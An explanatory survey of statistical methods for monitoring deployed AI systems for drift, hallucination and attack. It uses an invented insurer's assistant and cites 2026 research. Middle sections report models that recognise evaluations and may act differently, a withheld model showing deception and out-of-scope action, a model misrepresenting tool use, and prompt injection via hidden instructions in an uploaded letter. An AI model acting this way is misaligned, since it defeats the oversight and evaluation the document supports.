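# Monitoring deployed AI systems for drift, hallucination and adversarial weakness: methods and standards

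## Why testing before release is not enough

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people have begun to use it. This is necessary because a system that passed its tests can later get worse, state falsehoods as fact, or fail under an attack that no tester tried. Software engineers have long monitored running services for crashes and slow responses, but a failing language model usually keeps producing fluent text at normal speed, so these checks miss the failure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial working operation, which covers both a yearly audit and a dashboard that updates every minute.

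### Terms and a running example

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything around it, including the standing instructions that precede each question, the documents it can search, and the filters on its output. The same model can do well in one system and badly in another. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work.

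The worked examples from here on use an invented insurer whose assistant answers 20,000 customer questions a day. When a customer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe, the system searches the insurer's policy documents, passes the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows the customer the model's answer. A software company, the provider, built the assistant around a model it rents from an AI developer, and the insurer is the deployer. At release, 4% of the answers were wrong, or about 800 a day.

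That figure came from pre-deployment testing, in which testers evaluate a system on inputs they choose, before it goes into use. Suppose the insurer's staff wrote 2,000 questions, compared each answer with the ground truth (the correct answer or real outcome), and found 80 errors. The result is a baseline, a measurement taken at a stated time for comparison with later ones. With 2,000 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.1% to 4.9%, so a reading of 4.5% next month would not show that anything had changed.

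A language model also draws its words partly at random, and the same question can bring different answers on different occasions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore propose recording a baseline as a distribution. One puts the same question many times in fresh sessions, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and notes the share pᵢ that falls into each group. If the shares later become qᵢ, the total variation distance between the two is

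D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no answer in common). Suppose that at release 90% of replies to the burst-pipe question were "covered", 8% "not covered" and 2% "ask an agent", and that the shares have since moved to 80%, 15% and 5%. The distance is then 0.10. It gives the size of the change and leaves open whether the change is an improvement.

The sensitivity of a detector, whether human or automatic, is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it leaves unflagged. On the insurer's traffic, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 640 of the 800 wrong answers each day but also flag 1,920 of the 19,200 good ones, so three in four flags would be mistaken.

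### How measurement in use differs

Customers may ask a different mix of questions from the one the testers chose. Suppose nine in ten of the insurer's test questions concerned ordinary household cover, where the assistant got 3% wrong, and one in ten concerned floods, where it got 13% wrong, for an overall error rate of 4%. If floods account for four in ten questions after a wet winter, the error rate rises to 7%, or 1,400 wrong answers a day, even though the assistant has not changed.

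Tests built from chosen prompts can give a misleading picture of how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across successive releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One of OpenAI's conventional test sets consists of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, that test set predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about as often as chance. The researchers also took a uniform sample of recent real conversations, replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and graded the result. This method predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. However, 13 is a small sample, and across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, forecasts from this second test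 were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

A tester also has the correct answers before the test begins, whereas after release they arrive late, if at all. If an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers flood damage, the customer may learn the truth only months later, when the insurer rejects the claim, and a customer who never claims will not learn it. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that no component of that system compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's policies. The paper classes 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint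 or a manual review. The sample is small, and the true share may well be higher because the sample cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

The system around the model, which testers can hold fixed, also changes after release. The insurer revises a policy, an engineer rewords the standing instructions, the provider adds a search tool, and the AI developer may alter the model without announcing it. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of a single deployed model than it changed between that model and its successor, although they caution that changes to the standing instructions confound the comparison. Even a small mismatch between the test set-up and the live one can make a forecast inaccurate. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of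 every 100,000 turns, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, and little of it from a change in what users asked.

Monitoring repeats the same checks indefinitely, so false alarms accumulate. A release test that wrongly reports a problem one time in twenty is tolerable, because the team runs it once and can look into the result. If the insurer runs a check with the same false alarm rate every day, and nothing changes, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year, with a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. Requiring stronger evidence before each alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time (or the number of checked outputs) between a real change and the alarm.

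Attackers also get repeated attempts and learn from them. A fraudster may want the assistant to confirm in writing that a policy covers something it excludes. If a trick works once in 1,000 tries, a test with 100 tries will probably miss it, but someone who makes 1,000 tries after release has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That calculation assumes the tries are independent, whereas real attackers study the refusals, change their wording and share what worked. A team's pre-release tests therefore reflect only how attackers worked at the time.

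Testers can read every word of a test they wrote, but privacy limits how much they can read of customers' questions, which contain illnesses, addresses and bank details. Even at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve the models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, anything with an attached file, so their rates best describe the kinds of use they included. Outside auditors can see even less. When the team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

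### What testing before release does better

Pre-deployment testing is still necessary, and for some purposes, such as controlled comparison, monitoring is a poor substitute. Testers can give two versions of a model the same tasks, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, relies on such comparisons. On more than 54,000 simulated tasks from the company's own coding work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what the developer or user intended) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also replayed jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) from earlier rounds of testing to see whether they still worked. Comparisons are rarely as clean in live traffic, because two models released months apart have different users who ask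 different questions.

Testing is also the only acceptable way to study some failures, such as a model helping with an attack on a power grid, because waiting for a customer to ask would be too dangerous. It also helps with rare failures, since testers can create the dangerous situation deliberately, while ordinary traffic may contain no example for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying real conversations could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the insurer, something that rare would happen about every ten days. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

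A test can also stop a release before any customer encounters the fault. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The judgement rested on a comparison with the model's predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the new model did worse on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and the other of reporting the actions it had taken. Monitoring might have found the same faults after launch, but customers would already have been relying on the model's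 reports of its own work.

### Models that recognise tests

Using test results to predict how a model will behave after release assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. That assumption may fail if the model can tell them apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. Recent models have this ability to a considerable degree. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real task or an assessment. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that classed it as a test. The models' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript outscores a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest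 model scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which was not tested.

Models can easily spot conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Models can also recall well-known benchmarks from their training data, or infer from context that someone is probing a particular skill. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on context, so changing the format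 will probably not be enough to disguise a test. Replayed real conversations were much harder to spot, with only 5.12% labelled as tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so in the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer, and acting on it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic adjusted the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being under test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the scenarios staged to give it the opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares two experiments with different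 results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and saw at most small effects on the answers.

These results can both be right, because they involve different models and different behaviours: covert actions in staged scenarios and answers to questions. Editing the written reasoning may also miss awareness that doesn't appear in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of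 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are biased, and a larger test does not remove the bias. Suppose a model refuses all of 3,000 harmful requests in a test. The usual calculation puts its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the model treats those requests as it would treat real ones. If it refuses partly because it has recognised the test, another 30,000 requests will only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

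A model's ability to recognise tests probably weakens good results more than bad ones. When recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, it often improves it, so GPT-6.1 Astra may behave even worse in use than it did in the tests it failed. But a model may also misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences, as Li and colleagues note. How much this should concern the insurer depends on the behaviour. There is little reason to think that an assistant misreads a policy clause only when nobody is testing it. There is more reason to doubt that an assistant that refuses to disclose another customer's claim during a test would also refuse in use.

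### Drift, hallucination and adversarial weakness

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs (such as the flood questions after a wet winter), in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's own behaviour. A hallucination is a claim in a system's output that is presented as established but is false or not supported by the source material. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail, and adversarial weakness is the lack of it. A system can hallucinate or be easy to attack without drifting, since its hallucination rate and its vulnerability to attack can stay the same after release.

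In practice one failure often produces another. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the excess on a flood claim, the part the customer pays, is 250 euros, when it is 500. The insurer may have raised the figure in March while the searchable index still holds last year's document. The correct answer has then drifted from the source, and the assistant's false answer matches the retrieved passage, so a detector that compares answers only with retrieved passages will miss the error. Alternatively, the AI developer may have changed the model, which now misreads a table it used to read correctly. Or a fraudster may have uploaded a letter containing hidden instructions to quote the lower figure, and the same change to the model may have made it more likely to follow them.

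A hallucination can also become a means of attack. A customer who discovers that the insurer's assistant invents goodwill payments can coax it into promising one and keep the transcript. A burst of attempted attacks also changes the mix of incoming questions, so it may first appear as drift. Bajaj points out that a stale document index, an unannounced change by the provider and a missing check on outputs can all produce the same wrong answer, though each needs a different repair. If the error rate climbs from 4% to 7%, the insurer can't tell from that figure alone whether to refresh its documents, question its provider or look for an intruder.

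## Detecting changes in the data a system receives

Correct answers arrive late, if at all, so many monitors compare current inputs with those in the baseline and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. This comparison does not require correct answers, so it can cover all 20,000 questions a day. However, a change in the questions does not always affect the quality of the answers, which can also fall when the questions stay the same.

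### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X stand for an input and Y for the correct output. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, P(Y) how often each output is the correct one, and P(Y|X) how probable each output is given a particular input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the fact that the joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors in two ways:

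P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The extra flood questions after a wet winter are an example, because the correct answer to each has not changed.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that learns in August to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January the model reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak changes how many people have pneumonia but not how it looks on an X-ray, which makes a correction possible. Suppose the model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 2% of those who don't. If the share it flags rises from 2.1% to 6.4%, simple algebra shows that the true rate of disease has risen from 0.1% to 5%, without the need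 to diagnose any new patients.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). The higher excess on flood claims is an example, because customers keep asking the same question in the same words but the old answer is now wrong. Some definitions also require P(X) to stay constant, including the one in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that P(Y|X) changes. Under the stricter definition, no test on inputs alone can detect concept drift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same.

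For a system that searches documents, the classification also depends on what counts as the input X. A revised policy document causes concept drift if X is only the customer's question, but it changes P(X) if X includes the retrieved passages. In the second case, a monitor that checks the passages could detect the change.

Input data alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred. Lipton and colleagues point out that a model's current performance can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs without some assumption about what has stayed constant. A test for covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. Dolin and colleagues say this assumption typically can't be verified in practice unless it is tested explicitly, which requires labelled data.

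### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether the people now applying for credit resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. One sorts the inputs into categories, takes each category's share qⱼ in the baseline and its share pⱼ now, and adds up

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is 0 only if all the shares are identical. For a continuous quantity, such as the length of a question, one first divides the baseline into bins. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a page by the statistics software maker Minitab, puts about 10% of the baseline in each bin. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that the index becomes infinite if a category is empty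 in one of the two samples. For the insurer, this would happen as soon as customers asked about a topic missing from the baseline, so the insurer needs a catch-all category from the start.

Suppose the insurer sorts its questions into claims, cover and billing, and customers begin to ask more about billing.

| Topic | Share at baseline | Share now | Contribution to the index | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
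| Claims | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 2% |
| Cover | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2% |
| Billing | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 12% |

The index is 0.063, and a value below 0.1 is customarily taken to mean no substantial change. Yet the overall error rate has risen from 4% to 5%, which is 200 more wrong answers a day, because a larger share of the questions is now about the topic that the assistant handles worst. Conversely, if the shares moved to 20% claims, 60% cover and 20% billing, the index would be 0.48, nearly twice the customary threshold for action, but the error rate would still be 4%. The formula doesn't include error rates, so a move between two easy topics counts the same as a move from an easy topic to a hard one.

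The insurer can also use these counts to forecast the overall error rate, by multiplying each topic's current share by its error rate at release and adding the results. The forecast is 5%, before anyone has checked a new answer. It holds only if the error rate within each topic has stayed the same. If customers are asking about billing because a new tariff confuses them, and the assistant now gets 20% of those questions wrong, the overall rate is 7.4%.

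### How well founded the thresholds are

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name of the population stability index and its customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis on credit scoring. The statistician Jeffreys had introduced the quantity itself in the 1940s. In an example, Lewis treated a value below 0.10 as needing no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and one above 0.25 as a material change that might require a new model. Lewis did not derive these thresholds from how large a shift must be to do harm or how much the index varies by chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, found practitioners using them without considering the rates of false alarms or missed changes. The thresholds have also spread beyond credit scoring. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability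 index*, documentation for a general machine-learning tool, gives the same three bands.

A fixed threshold causes trouble because the index depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed and the baseline shares are known exactly, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of new inputs and B the number of categories. With the insurer's three topics, n × PSI exceeds 5.99 by chance 5% of the time. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore use a threshold of 0.12 for a sample of 50 questions and 0.0003 for a full day's 20,000. The customary threshold of 0.1 would be about right for a sample of 60. The insurer's index of 0.063 is below the customary threshold but about 200 times the threshold for a full day's questions.

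Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 observations in ten equally common categories and no change in the data, the index still reached 0.25, the customary threshold for building a new model, in 24% of the datasets. With 500 observations and a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of them. The researchers describe the second result as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but it is a less serious problem than the first. The index is close to its true value in a large sample, so it should stay below 0.25 when the true value is 0.1. The monitor has missed something only if a shift of that size does harm, which the insurer's example shows it sometimes does.

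Replacing the thresholds with a significance test fixes the false alarms in small samples, but in large samples the test flags changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues take a baseline of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size in which 50.5% are men. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 700 samples. The change is almost certainly real, but no bank would rebuild a model because of it. On the insurer's daily traffic, a shift of one percentage point from claims to billing would trigger a test at the 5% level, although it raises the error rate only from 4.0% to 4.1%.

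A better approach is to decide in advance how much change is tolerable and test whether the data exceed it. Potgieter and colleagues set a limit δ on how far any category's share may move. If error rates within the categories hold steady, the overall rate can then move by at most δ times the sum of those rates. The paper derives this bound for loan defaults, but it applies equally to wrong answers. The insurer's three rates add up to 16%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points, a shift in topics alone can add at most 0.8 points to its error rate. Choosing δ is still a business judgement, but the insurer can base it on the effect on its error rate.

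### Comparing numbers and comparing text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number without cutting them into bins. Take the length of each question in words. For every length z, one computes the share of old questions with at most z words, F_old(z), and the corresponding share of new questions, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

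Suppose the gap is widest at 20 words, with 60% of the old questions but only 48% of the new ones at or below that length. Z is then 0.12. With 500 questions in each sample, a gap above 0.086 would occur by chance only one time in twenty, so the test signals a change. With 100 in each sample, that limit rises to 0.19, and the same gap is too small to signal a change. The test requires values with a natural order, so it suits lengths and times of day but not topics such as claims and billing.

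Because a single number can't capture most of what matters about a question, monitors for text first turn each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token in its context. A common method called mean pooling then averages these lists into one for the whole question. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) adds a step that compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions before testing them.

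Each step discards information. Different questions can end up with nearly the same embedding, and no later test can recover a difference the embedding has lost. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that it is trivial to construct a shift that vanishes this way. They suspect that such shifts rarely arise by accident, but they do not offer their methods as a defence against an attacker. At the insurer, averaging could dilute a single "not", a changed sum of money, or one hidden instruction in a long uploaded letter. Embeddings also depend on the model that produces them, so the insurer has to embed old and new questions with the same version of the model. Otherwise a model update will look like a change in customers' questions.

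One can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension of the embeddings and combine the results. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also describes this approach. Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of dimensions. With 32 dimensions and an overall rate of 5%, at least one dimension must have a p-value below 0.16% to signal a change. Testing dimensions one at a time can still miss a change in how they combine. For example, if long questions used to arrive in the evening and short ones in the morning, and the two have swapped, the overall distributions of length and arrival time may each be unchanged.

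Maximum mean discrepancy compares all dimensions at once. It uses a kernel, a function that converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

and set σ to the median distance between points. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where each average runs over pairs of different questions. If old questions have an average similarity of 0.42 to one another, new ones 0.44, and old and new 0.40 across the two groups, the result is 0.06. To find out whether 0.06 is large, one pools all the questions, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the value, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the random deals reach 0.06, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method is expensive, because comparing one full day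 with another involves 400 million pairs across the two groups, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 new samples. It also loses power as the number of dimensions grows, and a value of 0.06 gives no hint of which questions are different.

Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones gives a result that is easier to interpret. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) labels old questions 0 and an equal number of new questions 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside. It then trains a classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the questions set aside. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy stays near 50%. With 2,000 questions set aside, an accuracy above 51.8% would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The test's ability to detect a change depends strongly on sample size. By the paper's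 formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 52% has a 56% chance of detecting the change with 2,000 questions set aside and a 99% chance with 10,000.

The classifier's accuracy also indicates how much the data has changed. The insurer's move towards billing questions has a total variation distance of 0.10, and a classifier given only each question's topic could be right at most 55% of the time. The insurer's staff can see what has changed by reading the questions that the classifier most confidently labels as new. However, the classifier will use any difference between the old and new questions. If the insurer redesigns its web form so that every message opens with a greeting, accuracy may approach 100% even though customers want the same things as before.

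No method is best in every case. In tests on scientific papers, with 216 papers set aside, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier distinguished work on two very different subjects, Bayesian methods and deep learning, in every trial, while maximum mean discrepancy succeeded in 91%. In experiments on small images, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by comparing a trained model's outputs on old and new data. The insurer could do the same by comparing the shares of replies that amount to "covered", "not covered" and "ask an agent". But such a comparison reveals a change in the inputs only if the model has stayed the same, which the insurer can't assume of a rented model.

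All these tests also treat the questions within each sample as independent draws from one stable source, but real traffic varies by day of the week and by season. Comparing a Monday with a Sunday will produce an alarm every week, so the baseline has to cover the same part of the cycle. Repeating a test daily requires sequential methods that keep false alarms from accumulating.

### Does a shift in prompts go with a loss of quality?

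Changes in what people ask a language model are easy to find. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures both the changes and their consequences with a framework called LENS. It uses English prompts from the WildChat collection to build 192 settings in which the training prompts differ from the evaluation prompts. They differ in time in 64 settings, in the kind of user (how early people began using the service and how heavily they used it) in 56, and in location in 72.

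The researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 sets of training prompts, making 81 models. They compared each one with a reference model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts in every setting, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs), GPT-4o, picked the better answer. The researchers measured the shift with MAUVE, a score computed from embeddings that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike and 0 when they are not. Randomly chosen pairs of WildChat samples scored 0.96.

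| Prompts differ in | MAUVE similarity | Lost to reference | Beat reference | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The loss rate is the share of comparisons that a model lost, however narrowly, to a rival trained on the right prompts. It was 73% on average, which does not mean that quality fell by 73% or that 73% of answers were wrong. A model could lose most comparisons and still answer acceptably.

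Within each group of settings, a larger shift tended to go with more losses. As more time passed between training and evaluation, similarity fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually alike, with a similarity of 0.54, and a model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% for location. The relation did not hold between groups, since different kinds of user produced a slightly smaller shift than time did but about twice the losses.

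The study design probably explains part of that discrepancy. In the time settings, the reference model trained on prompts from all months up to the one under evaluation, so its training data came partly from the same months as the other model's. In the other settings, the two models trained on separate groups. Even so, a monitor that reported only the similarity score would have ranked the settings wrongly. The choice of measure also matters, because perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the new prompts, hardly distinguished the shifted collections from random pairs.

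These figures don't apply directly to the insurer, because small models fine-tuned on one population's prompts are likely to be more sensitive to a change of population than a large general model that reads policy documents before it answers. Still, an insurer that begins to serve a new group of customers can't judge from the size of the shift how much worse its system's answers will be.

### Harmless alarms and missed failures

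*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a drift alarm would have been right, which LENS did not. It studied a small neural network that estimates how a radio signal becomes distorted on its way to a base station. Radio engineering is far from insurance, but the study used simulations, so the researchers knew the true error at every moment. They simulated ten types of radio environment at 13 signal-to-noise ratios. They called a condition harmful if the network's error was at least 1.5 times its error in a reference environment at the same signal-to-noise ratio, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times.

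The researchers compared three monitors, all set to a 5% false alarm rate in the reference environment. One checked for drift in the inputs and another for drift in the network's internal activations. The third estimated the network's error directly. Radio transmissions include pilot signals, whose content the receiver knows in advance, so the monitor could hide some pilots from the network and check how well the network reconstructed them.

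| Monitor | Alarms in harmful periods | Alarms in benign periods |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Direct error estimate | 82% | 9% |

The input monitor raised alarms almost as often when nothing was wrong as when the network was failing. It flagged 43% of periods in one benign environment, but 13% in an environment where performance had degraded severely. The activation monitor flagged 59% of periods in an environment the network had not been trained on, although the network's error had barely changed there. Averaging over five periods improved the direct monitor, bringing its detection rate to 96% and its false alarm rate to 8%, but pushed the benign alarm rates of both drift monitors above 50%. This is because more data makes harmless differences easier to detect, and the drift monitors cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

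The comparison favours the direct monitor because it defines harm using the same kind of error that this monitor estimates. That error was also an imperfect guide to what users of the network would experience. When Darabi and colleagues let the system choose between the neural network and a conventional method according to estimated error, it failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks in one scenario, compared with 16% to 17% for the conventional method alone. All the results come from simulation, and the alarm rates come from a single run. Other systems will have different rates, but the underlying problem is not specific to radio.

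### What an input alarm shows

An input alarm means that recent inputs differ from the baseline, in the features the monitor measures, by more than chance or a chosen tolerance allows. How strongly it suggests a fault depends on how often the monitor raises an alarm with and without a fault, and on how common faults are. If one period in ten is harmful, then at the rates in the radio study, an alarm from the input monitor raises the probability of harm from 10% to 12%, and no alarm lowers it to 9%. An alarm from the direct monitor raises it from 10% to 50%.

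The absence of an input alarm is therefore poor evidence that the insurer's assistant is still performing well. Its answers can get worse without an alarm because the excess on a policy has changed, because the AI developer has altered the model, because the embedding doesn't capture the difference that matters, or because the share of questions about billing has risen by less than the threshold. An alarm is more useful, provided the insurer treats it as a reason to check the answers and not as a finding that they have become worse. Dolin and colleagues accordingly distinguish the hypothesis that the data have changed from the hypothesis that performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ. Only the second gives a reason to repair the system, and testing it requires ground truth.

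The alarm can help staff decide which answers to check first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining correct answers for the inputs that a classifier most confidently labels as new, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. If the insurer's staff check 100 such questions and find three errors, the shift is probably harmless, whereas 25 errors would call for action the same day. Neither figure estimates the overall error rate, because the staff checked only the least familiar questions, and the assistant may do much worse on those than on the other 19,900.

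## Detecting a fall in accuracy when few answers can be checked

Because a shift in inputs is a poor guide to accuracy, a monitor also has to check some answers against the truth. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, tested an income-prediction model on data from Washington, DC and South Dakota. The inputs from the two places differed from the Californian baseline by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

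Checking answers takes skilled people's time, so monitors have to work with few labels, which are reliable verdicts on whether an answer was right. Suppose the insurer's staff check 200 of each day's 20,000 answers against the policies in force. They must pick the 200 at random, because a sample of answers that customers complained about, for example, would contain far more errors than the rest. If 4% of answers are wrong, the staff should find about 8 errors a day, but the count will vary by chance, falling between 3 and 13 on 19 days out of 20.

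### Repeated looks

A daily test at the 5% level that uses only that day's answers has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of raising at least one false alarm over 30 days in which accuracy does not change. If each test instead uses all the answers so far, the results overlap from day to day, so false alarms accumulate more slowly but still without limit.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured how repeatedly looking at results affects the error rate. It compared six equally good simulated models on 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results during each run. Standard methods, designed to err in at most 5% of runs, produced a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of them. The same methods erred in less than 4% of runs with a single planned look, so the repeated looks caused the extra errors. A method designed for continuous monitoring erred in 1.6% of runs.

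The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the insurer could run each daily test at a significance level of 0.05/365, or 0.014%. An alarm would then require at least 21 errors among the day's 200 answers. If the true error rate doubled to 8%, the count would reach 21 on only 12% of days, so detection would take about eight days on average. This method is inefficient because each test ignores earlier days' results. Fifteen errors on each of five consecutive days would not cause an alarm, although a total of 75 errors when 40 are expected is very unlikely to occur by chance.

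### CUSUM

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which Page published in 1954, carries evidence forward from one answer to the next. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from a comparison of two hypotheses, that the error rate is still at its old value p₀ or that it has risen to a new value p₁. Each checked answer adds a score z to a running total G, which can never fall below zero:

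Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under the new rate than under the old one. For a rise from 4% to 8%, it is

- ln(0.08/0.04) = +0.693 for a wrong answer
- ln(0.92/0.96) = −0.043 for a correct one

About 16 correct answers are therefore needed to cancel one wrong answer. While the error rate stays at 4%, the average score is negative and the total keeps returning to zero. At 8%, the average score is positive, and the total climbs until it passes a threshold h and triggers an alarm.

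A threshold of h gives an average of at least eʰ checked answers between false alarms (the average run length). The insurer checks 73,000 answers a year, so it can guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms by setting h to ln(73,000), or 11.2.

How quickly the total climbs after the change depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average score per answer at the new rate:

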